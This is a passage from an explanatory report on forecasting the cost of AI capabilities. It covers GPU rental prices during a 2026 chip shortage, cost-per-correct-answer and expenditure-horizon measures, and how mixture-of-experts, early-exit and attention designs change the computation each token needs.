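| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 years | 9% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years | 8% |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 years | – |

Over ten years, these rates give a buyer 31 times as much arithmetic per dollar but only about twice as much memory bandwidth. Two forecasters using the same chips and prices could disagree by a factor of almost 15 if one assumed that arithmetic sets the cost and the other assumed that memory bandwidth does.

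The launch price of each year's most powerful chip rose by 23% annually, faster than the prices of other chips. Its memory bandwidth rose by 30% annually, so bandwidth per dollar grew by less than 6% a year.

Batching offsets part of the problem, but the batch size needed to keep a chip's arithmetic units busy grows with the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth, which rose by about 32% a year. With parameters of the same size in bytes, a provider would need twice as many simultaneous users every two and a half years to maintain the same utilization. Smaller number formats don't increase the required batch size, since halving the bits doubles the arithmetic rate and halves the data to be read. If a provider can't find enough simultaneous users, its utilization will fall with each new chip generation, even though the chips' nominal price-performance improves.

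### How rents can rise while chips improve

An H100 does the same arithmetic per second today as it did in 2023, so its rental price tracks what renters pay for computation. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page shows that rents for one-year contracts fell for more than two years, from $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023 to between $1.45 and $1.95 in October 2025. The midpoint of the range fell by 44%, or about 21% a year.

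The rent on one-year contracts rose from about $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, returning to its level in the second quarter of 2024. If the price of computation had followed Epoch AI's trend over those five months, the rent would have fallen to about $1.44. SemiAnalysis wrote in April 2026 that most people in the industry had expected prices to keep falling because Blackwell chips could do the same work for much less.

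The cost of making chips sets rents only when supply can adjust. New chips need factory capacity, memory and finished data centers, which take months or years to add, so the number of chips for rent is almost fixed in the short run. If 120 customers each want one of 100 available chips, the rent rises until 20 customers give up, so it depends on how much computing is worth to them. SemiAnalysis argued that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before many users dropped out.

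Demand grew very quickly at the time, driven by AI agents that write software, by image and video generation, and by models with public weights. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) says that Anthropic's annualized revenue grew by $6 billion in February and would have grown more with more computing. Shortages of advanced wafers and memory held back supply, and higher server prices led some operators to delay or abandon new installations. Customers who couldn't get Blackwell chips rented H100s instead, and some renewed old contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier.

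In a shortage, the gains from better chips go largely to the companies that own them. On September 7, 2026, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour and a B200 for $6.75 on Ornn, a trading platform for computing, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The B200 has about 2.25 times the peak 16-bit rate of the H100, so the same arithmetic cost only 9% less on the newer chip. Buyers of the related GB200, by contrast, got 76% more performance per dollar than buyers of the H100. For many AI workloads, the B200's larger and faster memory makes the saving greater than 9%, but renters still received much less of the improvement than buyers did.

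List prices can hide a shortage, because cloud companies often leave their on-demand rates unchanged for months even as they run out of chips. SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out from February 2026, while its broader index of rental prices stayed at about $2.80. By the middle of the year, SemiAnalysis knew of only a few of the newer cloud companies that still offered one-year rentals, and some of these wanted full payment in advance. Paying for a year up front instead of monthly adds about 5% to the cost for a customer who borrows at 10% interest, and the hourly rate does not include this.

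A shortage raises prices but need not change the long-run trend. A doubling of rental prices cancels 1.7 years of progress at Epoch AI's rate. When the shortage ends, the price of computation can fall faster than chips improve. This happened with the H100, which according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s* rented for about $4.70 an hour at first in 2023, then climbed above $8 before falling to around $2. Anyone who measured the trend from that peak would have badly overestimated how fast computing gets cheaper.

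### Rental prices in autumn 2026

Renting an H100 probably cost more in autumn 2026 than in March, but the exact price depends on the measure. Ornn's price rose 22% in the month before September 7. The index of completed rentals that EconoTimes reported was lower, at $2.74 in mid-October, after rising 4.6% in 30 days.

Cloud rental prices rose most for the newest chips. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracked advertised on-demand prices between October 2024 and November 2026. The median price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for chips released since 2024 and from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023, while the price of older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Part of the increase for the newest chips may come from changes in which chips were listed, since the listings differ from month to month and this group includes both the B200 and a consumer graphics card.

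Prices for a single chip model avoid that problem. Сизов (2026) reports in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian news report from early December, that the B200's rent on Ornn rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in three months, an increase of 40%. SemiAnalysis' index rose 20% over the same period, from $5.52 to $6.62. Both sources show the rent of an unchanged chip rising quickly.

Other signs suggested that the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in late November. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reported that SpaceX had cut its rents for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour, and that Anthropic was handing chips back. New US limits on Chinese companies' remote access to chips were expected to free up more chips. The SpaceX cut is compatible with rising average rents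 because $11 is still well above both B200 indexes. The index providers that Сизов cites saw a small, one-time dip in on-demand prices after the new limits and no wider fall in demand. In early December, it was too soon to tell whether rents had peaked.

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices fell during 2026 while GPU rents rose, so chip rents did not indicate even the direction of prices for customers who paid by the token. The second premise, that the prices buyers pay follow the price of hardware, failed that year for companies that rented chips, because rents rose while hardware prices fell. It may have held for those that bought tokens, since token prices also fell, but tokens can also become cheaper because models need less computation or providers accept thinner margins.

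## What the cost of a capability means

Chips, rented chip hours and tokens are inputs to the result a buyer wants, such as a working program or a correct proof. The price of that result can move differently from the price of any input. Economists encountered this problem long ago with artificial light.

In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994), Nordhaus compared two measures of the cost of lighting. One was a traditional price index of the things people buy to make light, such as candles, lamps and fuel. The other was his estimate of the price of light itself, in lumen-hours. A candle gives off 13 lumens and a modern bulb almost 100 times as much, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. According to The Economist's *The trouble with GDP* (2016), the prices of the things people bought rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992, while the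 price of a lumen-hour fell more than a hundredfold. The ratio between the two measures grew by 3.6% a year, which compounds to roughly a thousandfold over the period.

People did not spend less on lighting when it became cheaper. *Seven centuries of energy services* (2006) estimates that the price of lighting in the United Kingdom fell to less than a three-thousandth of its 1800 level by 2000, while the amount each person used grew to 6,500 times its 1800 level. If the price had fallen to exactly a three-thousandth, spending per person would have slightly more than doubled.

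Forecasting AI costs from chip or token prices is like forecasting the cost of lighting from the prices of lamps and fuel. The cost of light can be measured per lumen-hour, but a capability has no natural unit. A forecaster has to choose a set of tasks and a standard of success, and then decide what to count as the cost.

### From tokens to correct answers

The price per token is the easiest figure to look up, but it depends on the type of token. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the bill for programming tasks at the list prices of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. At the low reasoning setting, output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 54% of the bill, while text reread from the model's cache made up 90% of the tokens and 27% of the bill. An output token therefore cost about 50 times as much as a cached one.

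The cost per attempt is what a customer pays for one try at a task, whether or not it succeeds. It depends on how many tokens of each kind the model uses, so a model with a lower list price can cost more per attempt. *Switchcraft* (2026) compares two small models, Qwen-3.5-9B and GPT-5-nano, on 9,732 requests. They have the same input price and Qwen has the lower output price, but Qwen cost 29% more per request because it used more tokens.

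A cheap attempt is no bargain if it usually fails. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the cost of a correct answer to a problem as

cost-of-pass = C ÷ R,

where C is the average cost of one attempt and R is the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model needs 1 ÷ R of them on average to get its first correct answer. A model that charges $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs $0.50 per correct answer. Another that charges $0.30 and succeeds 90% of the time costs $0.33, so the model with the dearer attempt offers the cheaper capability.

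The cost of a capability has to include failed attempts, which often cost more than successful ones. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), failed runs cost 1.27 times as much as successful ones. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of proofs about systems software, describes one task on which Claude Opus 4.5 cost more than $500 before it gave up. GPT-5 cost an average of $0.52 per task attempted on the same benchmark and proved 56% of the tasks, so each proof cost $0.93.

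The formula also assumes that the customer can recognize a correct answer for free. If a person has to check every attempt, at $1 per check, the two models in the example cost $5.50 and $1.44 per correct answer. Checking increases the more reliable model's cost advantage from a third to almost three-quarters.

Erol and colleagues show that cost-of-pass can be badly misleading when it leaves out the cost of checking answers. They told a small model to guess at random on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002, while the best figure for any model that tried to answer the questions, with a human expert as backup, was $8.07. Four random guesses at a four-option question include one correct answer on average, but they are no use to a customer who can't tell which one is correct.

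Cost-of-pass adds one term, the success rate R, to the cost equation from earlier in the report. If p is the price of a FLOP and A is the average computation per attempt, adjusted for utilization, the cost per correct answer is p × A ÷ R. The growth rate of this cost is the growth rate of p, plus that of A, minus that of R. A model that succeeds twice as often with the same computation halves the cost per correct answer, even if chip prices don't fall.

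### Averaging over easy and hard problems

Most benchmarks contain both easy and hard problems, and there are two ways to average their costs. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of each, every attempt costs $0.10, and a model always solves the easy problems but solves hard ones 10% of the time. An easy problem then costs $0.10 per correct answer and a hard one costs $1. The first method averages these two costs, which gives $0.55. The second divides the cost of an attempt by the average success rate, 55%, which gives $0.18.

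Attempting ten easy problems and ten hard ones once each costs $2 and solves 11 on average, or $0.18 per solution. Solving all 20 requires retrying the hard ones until each is solved, which raises the expected total to $11, or $0.55 per problem. Both figures are correct, but the lower one mostly reflects easy problems because it leaves out the retries needed to solve every hard one.

When every attempt costs the same, averaging the cost per success over problems gives a figure at least as high as dividing total spending on all runs by the number of successes. The gap grows as success rates spread out. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) uses the second method. Readers comparing figures from two papers should check that both use the same one.

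The choice of average also affects the trend. If a new model solves hard problems 50% of the time instead of 10%, and an attempt still costs $0.10, the average cost per solution across problems falls from $0.55 to $0.15, or by 73%. Dividing the cost of an attempt by the average success rate instead gives a fall from $0.18 to $0.13, or 27%. Cheaper chips, by contrast, reduce both averages by the same percentage.

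*The Retry Tax* (2026) shows that retries succeed less often than first attempts because the tasks that remain are harder. Suppose a model has a 90% success rate on half its tasks and a 10% success rate on the other half. One attempt at each task solves half of them, and nine in ten of the remaining tasks come from the harder group, so the same model solves only 18% of them in the next round. In one set of recorded runs, allowing more attempts raised the share of completed tasks from 59.7% to 70.0% and the average cost per completed task from $0.70 to $1.32. These averages imply that each additional completed task cost about $4.90.

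A problem that the model never solves has no finite cost. One such problem among a thousand makes the average cost per problem infinite, while total spending divided by total successes is still finite. Erol and colleagues avoid the infinite average by having a human expert solve a problem whenever that is cheaper. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, cost about $0.02 per attempt on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, and solved 77% of them, which works out to about 2.6 cents per success. With a human taking over the problems that the model never solved, the average was $2.03, roughly 80 times as much.

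Most of that $2.03 is therefore the expert's pay. When Erol and colleagues used Indian wages instead of US wages, the figure fell to $0.49, although the model and its price were the same. A trend in this measure is weak evidence about hardware as long as people do even a small share of the work.

### Score as a function of spending

A customer can often buy a better result from the same model by letting it work longer or make more attempts, so a single cost describes only one point on a curve of score against spending. In a July 2026 note, METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, describes each system by a function S(x), its score after spending x dollars, and derives the common measures of cost and ability from that function. A similar function, H(x), gives a person's score with the same budget.

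A made-up example shows how the measures differ. Suppose the task is to speed up a program, a person charges $1 for each point of improvement, and an AI agent makes quick progress at first but then slows down:

H(x) = x  and  S(x) = 6√x.

The table also shows what happens if the price of computing halves and the agent's cost falls with it, so that S(x) becomes 6√(2x).

| Measure | How to find it | Value | Value after prices halve | No finite value if |
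|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget of $16 | S(16) | 24 points | 34 points | – |
| Cost at a fixed score of 12 points | Smallest x at which S(x) reaches 12 | $4 | $2 | The agent never reaches the score |
| Cost relative to a person at 12 points | Person's cost ÷ agent's cost | 3 | 6 | Either never reaches the score |
| Largest saving | Greatest gap between the person's and the agent's cost for the same score | $9 | $18 | The gap keeps growing |
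| Expenditure horizon | Largest x at which S(x) is at least H(x) | $36 | $72 | The agent never falls behind |

The argument from chip prices is about the fixed-capability cost, which is the cost of reaching a fixed score. Only this measure falls in step with the price of computing. Most benchmarks report the score at a fixed budget, which may not change at all when costs fall. For example, if an agent's score stops rising after the first $5 of spending, halving the agent's prices doesn't change its score on a $16 budget.

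Frontier cost is the cost of running the best-scoring system at a given date. Because each new record raises the score that system must reach, frontier cost can rise while the cost of any given score falls, and it has. Erol and colleagues use the similar term "frontier cost-of-pass" for the lowest cost of solving a problem with any available model or a human expert. A new model can lower this cost but not raise it, because customers can still choose the old ones.

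These measures also depend on what the agent knows about its budget. METR points out that someone with a week to work will choose a different strategy from someone with a day, so an agent's progress one day into a week-long run may understate what it could achieve if it knew it had only a day.

### Comparing an agent with a person

The expenditure horizon is the budget above which a person achieves more than an agent for the same money. In the example, an agent achieves 18 points with $9, while a person achieves 9. They are equal at $36, and the person does better above that. The measure uses the whole curve, so nobody has to pick a budget or a target score in advance.

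METR (2026) tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model to calculate that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. It then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvement and had a horizon of zero. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a horizon of $3,300, which corresponds to a speedup of about 1.3% at the human rate.

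That number depends heavily on the assumed price of human work. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 of human labor, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 is $120, because a person overtakes the agent before it finds most of its improvements. If it costs $10,000, the horizon is $14,400. METR thinks the ranking of models is more reliable than the dollar values, though GPT-5.5 ranks slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 under the $1,000 assumption and behind it under the other two.

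Cheaper computing might barely change these horizons. Experiments on rented chips made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR expects that a more economical setup would save much of that. But the best agents' scores were hardly rising with spending where their curves met the human line, so reaching the same scores for less money would not have moved that point much. The made-up agent in the table doubled its horizon when prices halved only because its score was still rising.

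The expenditure horizon exists only if extra spending stops helping agents sooner than it stops helping people. This was true of the agents METR tested, but an agent that beats a person at every budget has no crossing point. Shortly before agents reach that level, the two curves rise at nearly the same rate, so a small error moves the crossing a long way. Cost relative to a person can still be measured when there is no crossing point. If an agent does the same job for a tenth of the price, the ratio of the person's cost to the agent's is 10, whether or not a person would do better at some larger budget.

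### Before a capability exists

Cheaper hardware shifts an agent's curve to the left because it divides the cost of every score the agent can reach by the same factor. It does not raise the score at which the curve flattens. A new model can both shift the curve and raise that score. Forecasts from chip prices work much better if new models mainly lower the cost of what earlier models could already do.

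McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested this on models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between April 2025 and April 2026. They gave the models 5 million to 100 million tokens per run, often far more than benchmarks usually allow, and ran each task at least five times. They separated the progress between model generations into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve them.

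| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber CTFs (hacking puzzles) | Higher | Higher | Fewer |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Higher | Higher | Fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Higher | Higher | Fewer |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | Higher | Higher | No clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Higher | Higher | No clear change |
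| HealthBench (medical questions) | Higher | No clear change | Fewer |

Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks, and on three of them the gains were concentrated on the hardest tasks. Token savings were less consistent. Newer models attempt harder problems, which could hide some savings, but McFadyen and colleagues found similar results when they compared models only on tasks that all of them could solve.

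A larger budget would not always have helped the older models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off early, while most later models kept improving with more tokens. This suggests that some problems were beyond the older models at any realistic price, although the test had only 12 problems and used one simple setup for all models. The evidence is weaker on TerminalBench, where all six models were still improving at the limit of 10 million tokens, so an older model with a larger budget might have solved some of the tasks that only newer models solved.

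If no system can do a task at any budget, the task has no finite cost and no earlier prices from which to extend a trend. Falling chip prices can help predict when an existing ability will become affordable. They can predict when a new ability will arrive only if the main obstacle is a lack of computation, as Moravec and Kurzweil largely assumed.

A problem that seems impossible for a model may only be expensive. A model that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds once in a thousand tries has a cost-of-pass of $100. If its successor succeeds one time in ten at the same price, the cost-of-pass falls to $1. Hardware improving at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year would take more than 11 years to achieve the same reduction. Researchers rarely run enough attempts to measure such low success rates. Erol and colleagues ran each model eight times per problem, and a model with a 5% chance of success will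 fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. Its measured cost-of-pass is then infinite, although its true cost-of-pass is 20 times the price of an attempt.

Economists have a similar difficulty with new products, which have no price before they go on sale. They could in theory use the reservation price, the most that a buyer would have paid, but The Economist explains that official price indexes add new products without this adjustment. For an AI capability, Erol and colleagues use the pay of a human expert in place of the missing price. If an expert charges $20 for a task and the first capable model does it for $2, the recorded price falls tenfold on the day of release. If the expert charges $4, the same model produces only a twofold fall. This method can't be used for work that no person can do, because there is no expert's pay to compare.

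## Models that do different amounts of computation for different inputs

Premise 5 of the argument from chip prices is that a single number can represent the computation a capability needs. Modern AI models seem to be counterexamples, because the input can affect which parameters a model uses, how many it uses for each token, and how many tokens it writes. If the input affects only which parameters the model uses, the amount of arithmetic per token stays the same.

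Conditional computation is any design in which the input determines which parts of a model run, or how much of it runs. According to *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), it was originally meant to give models more capacity without more computation per example. Most large models with published designs still use it for this purpose, and only a few use it to vary the amount of computation between inputs.

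### How a mixture of experts works

Each layer of a language model has an attention step and a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately and holds most of the layer's parameters. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the steps for the model on which DeepSeek R1 is based:

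1. The token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, u. For each expert i, the router holds a list of the same length, eᵢ. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score sᵢ between 0 and 1.
2. The router picks the k experts with the highest scores, which is called top-k routing.
3. It divides each chosen score by the sum of the chosen scores. This gives weights gᵢ that add up to 1.
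4. The chosen experts process u, and the layer adds up their outputs:

output = u + S(u) + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(u).

Eᵢ(u) is the output of expert i, and S(u) is the output of the shared experts, which process every token.

Suppose a layer has four experts and k is 2. If a token's scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first two experts run, with weights of 0.57 and 0.43. If the next token's scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.15, the second and third experts run, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Two experts run for each token, even though the second token's top two scores are much lower.

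Without a correction, the router could send most tokens to a few experts and overload the chips that hold them. DeepSeek adds a bias to each expert's score when picking experts, and lowers it after each training step for experts that received too many tokens. The bias affects which experts run but not the weights given to their outputs.

Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, gives an approximate formula for the number of active parameters. With the parameters that run for every token combined into one term, it is

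active parameters ≈ always-on parameters + (k ÷ N) × parameters in routed experts,

where N is the number of experts the router can choose from. Like R1, DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. Its router picks 8 of 256 experts, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). The formula then implies that the routed experts hold about 654 billion parameters, of which 20 billion run for each token, and that another 17 billion always run.

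By the 2-FLOP rule, each token takes 74 billion FLOP, compared with 1,342 billion for a dense model of the same total size. The amount is the same whether the token is a comma or part of the key step in a proof. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) notes that in mixtures of experts generally, routing changes which experts run but not the total computation.

The first few layers of DeepSeek-V4 pick experts with a fixed formula that uses only the token's identity (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), so the choice doesn't depend on how difficult the text is. The model also uses the input to calculate some of the weights that connect its layers, but it does the same arithmetic whatever their values. *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* (2026) counts input-dependent weights as conditional computation only if they change what the model runs afterward.

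### Sparsity lowers the cost of every token

Developers have made mixtures of experts much sparser since 2023, meaning that a smaller share of the parameters runs for each token.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 46.7 billion | 13 billion | 28% | 26 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 74 billion |
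| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | 65 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 26 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 98 billion |

For a forecast, the important change is that models need less computation to reach a given score. The base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, before the training that turns it into an assistant, beats the base version of DeepSeek-V3.2 on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, with about a third of the active parameters. Sparsity doesn't explain all of the improvement, because DeepSeek also trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3. Computation per token fell for every input, and a forecast based on chip prices alone would have missed this.

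In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of running open models on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark. Mixtures of experts were usually the cheapest way to reach a high score, while dense models were cheaper at the lowest scores. No dense model in the sample had an error rate much below 40%. Gundlach and colleagues don't attribute the difference to architecture, because the mixtures of experts were often newer and may have had better data and training.

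Making mixtures of experts sparser may bring smaller gains. The Chinese delivery company Meituan writes on the model card for *LongCat-2.0* that sparsity in these models has "crossed the sweet spot". Instead of adding more experts, Meituan put 135 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters into lookup tables indexed by short sequences of tokens.

### Stopping early

Adaptive computation time is the oldest well-known method for varying the amount of computation. Alex Graves proposed it in 2016 for recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. The network can repeat its calculation at each step, producing a halting score each time, and moves on once the scores add up to almost 1. The expected computation per step is the FLOP for one repetition times the average number of repetitions, which a penalty during training keeps down. Graves tested the method on small networks.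 When they predicted Wikipedia text character by character, they used more repetitions where the next character was hard to predict, but their predictions improved little.

Raposo and colleagues point out that varying the amount of computation by input may not suit current chips, which work best when the size of every calculation is known in advance.

Early exit applies a similar idea to the layers of a language model. If the prediction for the next token already looks settled at a middle layer, the model skips the remaining layers. This reduces the expected FLOP per token by the average share of layers skipped.

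Early exit, which skips a model's later layers, saves very little in recent models. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, measured how many layers six models could skip while losing at most five percentage points of accuracy. They tested 100 questions each from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, which contains school maths problems. The exit rule relied on the actual similarity between each layer's output and the final one. A real system has to estimate that similarity, so these savings are close to a best case.

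| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.3% | 4.5% |

Even a 7.3% saving equals only about ten weeks of hardware progress at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year. Wei and colleagues think newer training methods leave fewer redundant layers, so the model's prediction keeps changing until near the last layer. How early a model could stop depended mostly on the model and only weakly on the task, so there is little room for large savings on easy questions. Developers can train a model specifically for early exit, but this adds cost and can change how the model behaves.

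### Mixture-of-Depths and its fixed budget

Mixture-of-Depths, a design from Google DeepMind, lets tokens skip individual layers. In each layer with a router, the router scores every token, and the layer processes only the tokens with the highest scores. The others pass through unchanged. The developer sets the number of processed tokens before training, so the total computation for a text of a given length is fixed.

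In the best version Raposo and colleagues found, every other layer processed only 256 of 2,048 tokens, or 12.5%. Excluding attention, the average token takes (100% + 12.5%) ÷ 2 = 56% of the arithmetic it would take in a standard model of the same size. A single token takes between 50% and 100%, depending on how many layers it skips.

The tests covered models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters. One version with 220 million parameters predicted text slightly better than the best standard model trained with the same amount of computation, and each training step was over 60% faster. Choosing at random which tokens skipped layers gave much worse results, so the saving depends on skipping the right ones. Tokens tended to go through more layers when the next token was less predictable.

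These results are averages over ordinary text, and the tests did not measure accuracy on hard problems separately. The fixed budget may be a weakness on hard problems. Computation varies between tokens, but each layer processes the same number of tokens in any two texts of the same length, so a text full of difficult steps gets exactly as much computation as an easy one.

The budget is less strict when the model generates text. The router would have to compare each token with later ones that don't exist yet, so a small extra network predicts whether the token's score would have been among the highest. Its predictions were right at least 97% of the time, and output quality hardly changed.

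### Zero-computation experts

Raposo and colleagues also tried adding experts that do nothing to a mixture of experts. Meituan used this idea on a large scale in LongCat-Flash, a deployed model with 560 billion parameters. According to LMSYS (2025), it has 512 ordinary experts and 256 zero-computation experts, which return their input unchanged. The router picks 12 for each token, and any zero-computation experts among them require no arithmetic. If every expert is picked equally often, the average number of ordinary experts is

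12 × 512 ÷ (512 + 256) = 8.

*LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives a range of 18.6 to 31.3 billion active parameters per token, with an average of about 27 billion. Each additional ordinary expert used in every layer adds about 1.06 billion active parameters, so the range matches tokens that use from 0 to 12 ordinary experts per layer, and the average matches 8. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, a token takes 37 to 63 billion FLOP, with an average of 54 billion. The most arithmetic a token can take is therefore only 1.7 times the least.

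The developers set the average number of ordinary experts used per token to eight. Without a constraint, training makes too little use of the zero-computation experts, so a controller adjusts the biases of the ordinary experts until the average reaches the target. The average then stayed within 1% of eight. Individual tokens varied more, with a standard deviation of about three experts. Even if the same tokens got the extra experts in every layer, one standard deviation would be only 3.2 billion parameters, or 12% of the average used per token.

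Meituan tested the design on two versions of a smaller model. One used 6 billion active parameters for every token. The other used between 4.2 and 7.0 billion, depending on the token, with the same average number of ordinary experts, and it predicted text better throughout training. Meituan used the design to improve quality for the same computation, and the technical report gives no figure for the computation saved at equal quality.

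LongCat-Flash used more experts on English text than on Chinese or mathematical text, so the extra computation doesn't go to the subjects that people find hard. Its first layer used fewer experts on numbers, punctuation and words such as "the". A maths problem may be hard as a whole even though many of its tokens are easy to predict.

### Successors in 2026

*Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) reports that LongCat-Flash-Lite, a smaller successor with 68.5 billion parameters, uses 2.9 to 4.5 billion of them per token. Meituan offers LongCat-2.0 on its website and has deployed it at large scale. Its model card lists about 48 billion active parameters and doesn't give a range.

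Other versions of the idea are still at the research stage. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) adds "null experts" to standard top-k routing, and the model skips these when the router picks them. In *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), each expert takes the tokens with the highest scores for it, so some tokens get several experts and others none. In the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter model with a fixed budget, fewer than 1.1% of tokens got no routed expert, and shared experts still processed those tokens. Expert-choice routing suits diffusion models because they work on many tokens at once and don't have to wait for later ones.

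Most large models with published designs, including DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2, still use a fixed k. Li's August 2026 survey treats variable computation as an offshoot of mainstream development, partly because the slowest tokens can delay answers even when average computation is controlled. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish enough about their leading models to tell whether the amount of arithmetic per token varies.

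### How much computation a token needs

Giving easy tokens less computation could save much more than any of these designs does. In *What Does a Token Cost?*, Du, Han and colleagues (2026) had a 72-billion-parameter model answer maths and programming problems, and kept the correct answers. They then gave smaller models the text up to each token and checked which could predict that token exactly. A 0.5-billion-parameter model predicted 92–95% of the tokens.

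The few remaining tokens need a lot of computation. If each token comes from the smallest model that gets it right, the 10% of tokens that need the most computation account for 64–80% of the total, so eliminating the computation for all the other tokens would reduce the total by only another 20–36%.

Predicting a token in a correct text is also much easier than writing the text. When the 0.5-billion-parameter model took over for one token, accuracy didn't measurably change. Accuracy dropped by 9.4 percentage points when it took over for 64 tokens and by 54 points when it wrote the whole answer. The 92–95% figure therefore greatly overstates how much of the work a small model could do alone.

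A perfect rule for switching between the two models would still help. On 500 maths problems, Du and colleagues let the small model write only the tokens they already knew it would get right. This gave 69.6% accuracy at an estimated 5.1 seconds per answer, compared with 68.4% at 7.6 seconds for the best rule based on the small model's confidence. In practice this information isn't available in advance, and tokens that need a large model are hard to recognize. Features such as word length, word frequency and the presence of digits explained only about 3% of the variation. The tests mostly used correct answers, so they covered few very difficult problems.

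### Attention and the length of the text

Even a dense model does more arithmetic per token on a long text than on a short one. To process a token, the attention step compares it with every earlier token and then adds up information from all of them, weighted by the results. Both parts take one multiplication and one addition for each number in the model's attention heads, so

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × P + 4 × L × d × n.

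P is the number of active parameters, L the number of layers, d the total width of the attention heads and n the number of earlier tokens. LLaMA 2-13B, the model from the earlier KV cache example, has 40 layers and a width of 5,120. The table below shows the arithmetic for a dense model with these dimensions, though LLaMA 2-13B itself can't handle texts as long as those in the lower rows.

| Earlier tokens | FLOP for the parameters | FLOP for attention | Total (1,000 earlier tokens = 1) |
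|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26 billion | 0.8 billion | 1 |
| 10,000 | 26 billion | 8 billion | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 26 billion | 82 billion | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 26 billion | 819 billion | 32 |

A token near the end of a million-token text takes 32 times as much arithmetic as one near the start, compared with a maximum factor of 1.7 in LongCat-Flash. Doubling a text's length doubles the total arithmetic for the parameters but quadruples it for attention. This increase depends on length, not difficulty, so a simple question about a long contract can take far more computation per token than a short, hard maths problem.

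Sparse attention limits this growth by using only some of the earlier tokens. In DeepSeek's version, a small component called an indexer quickly scores every earlier token, and the full attention step processes only the highest-scoring ones. If the model in the table used only 2,000 earlier tokens at a length of 100,000, attention would take 1.6 billion FLOP per token instead of 82 billion. The indexer adds a smaller amount of computation, which still grows with the length of the text because it scores every earlier token.

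LongCat-2.0 also reduces the indexer's work. Its indexer first scores whole blocks of text, then looks at individual tokens only in the highest-scoring blocks. Neighboring layers share the result. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) describes tests of the method on models with 69 billion and 560 billion parameters, using texts of up to 512,000 tokens.

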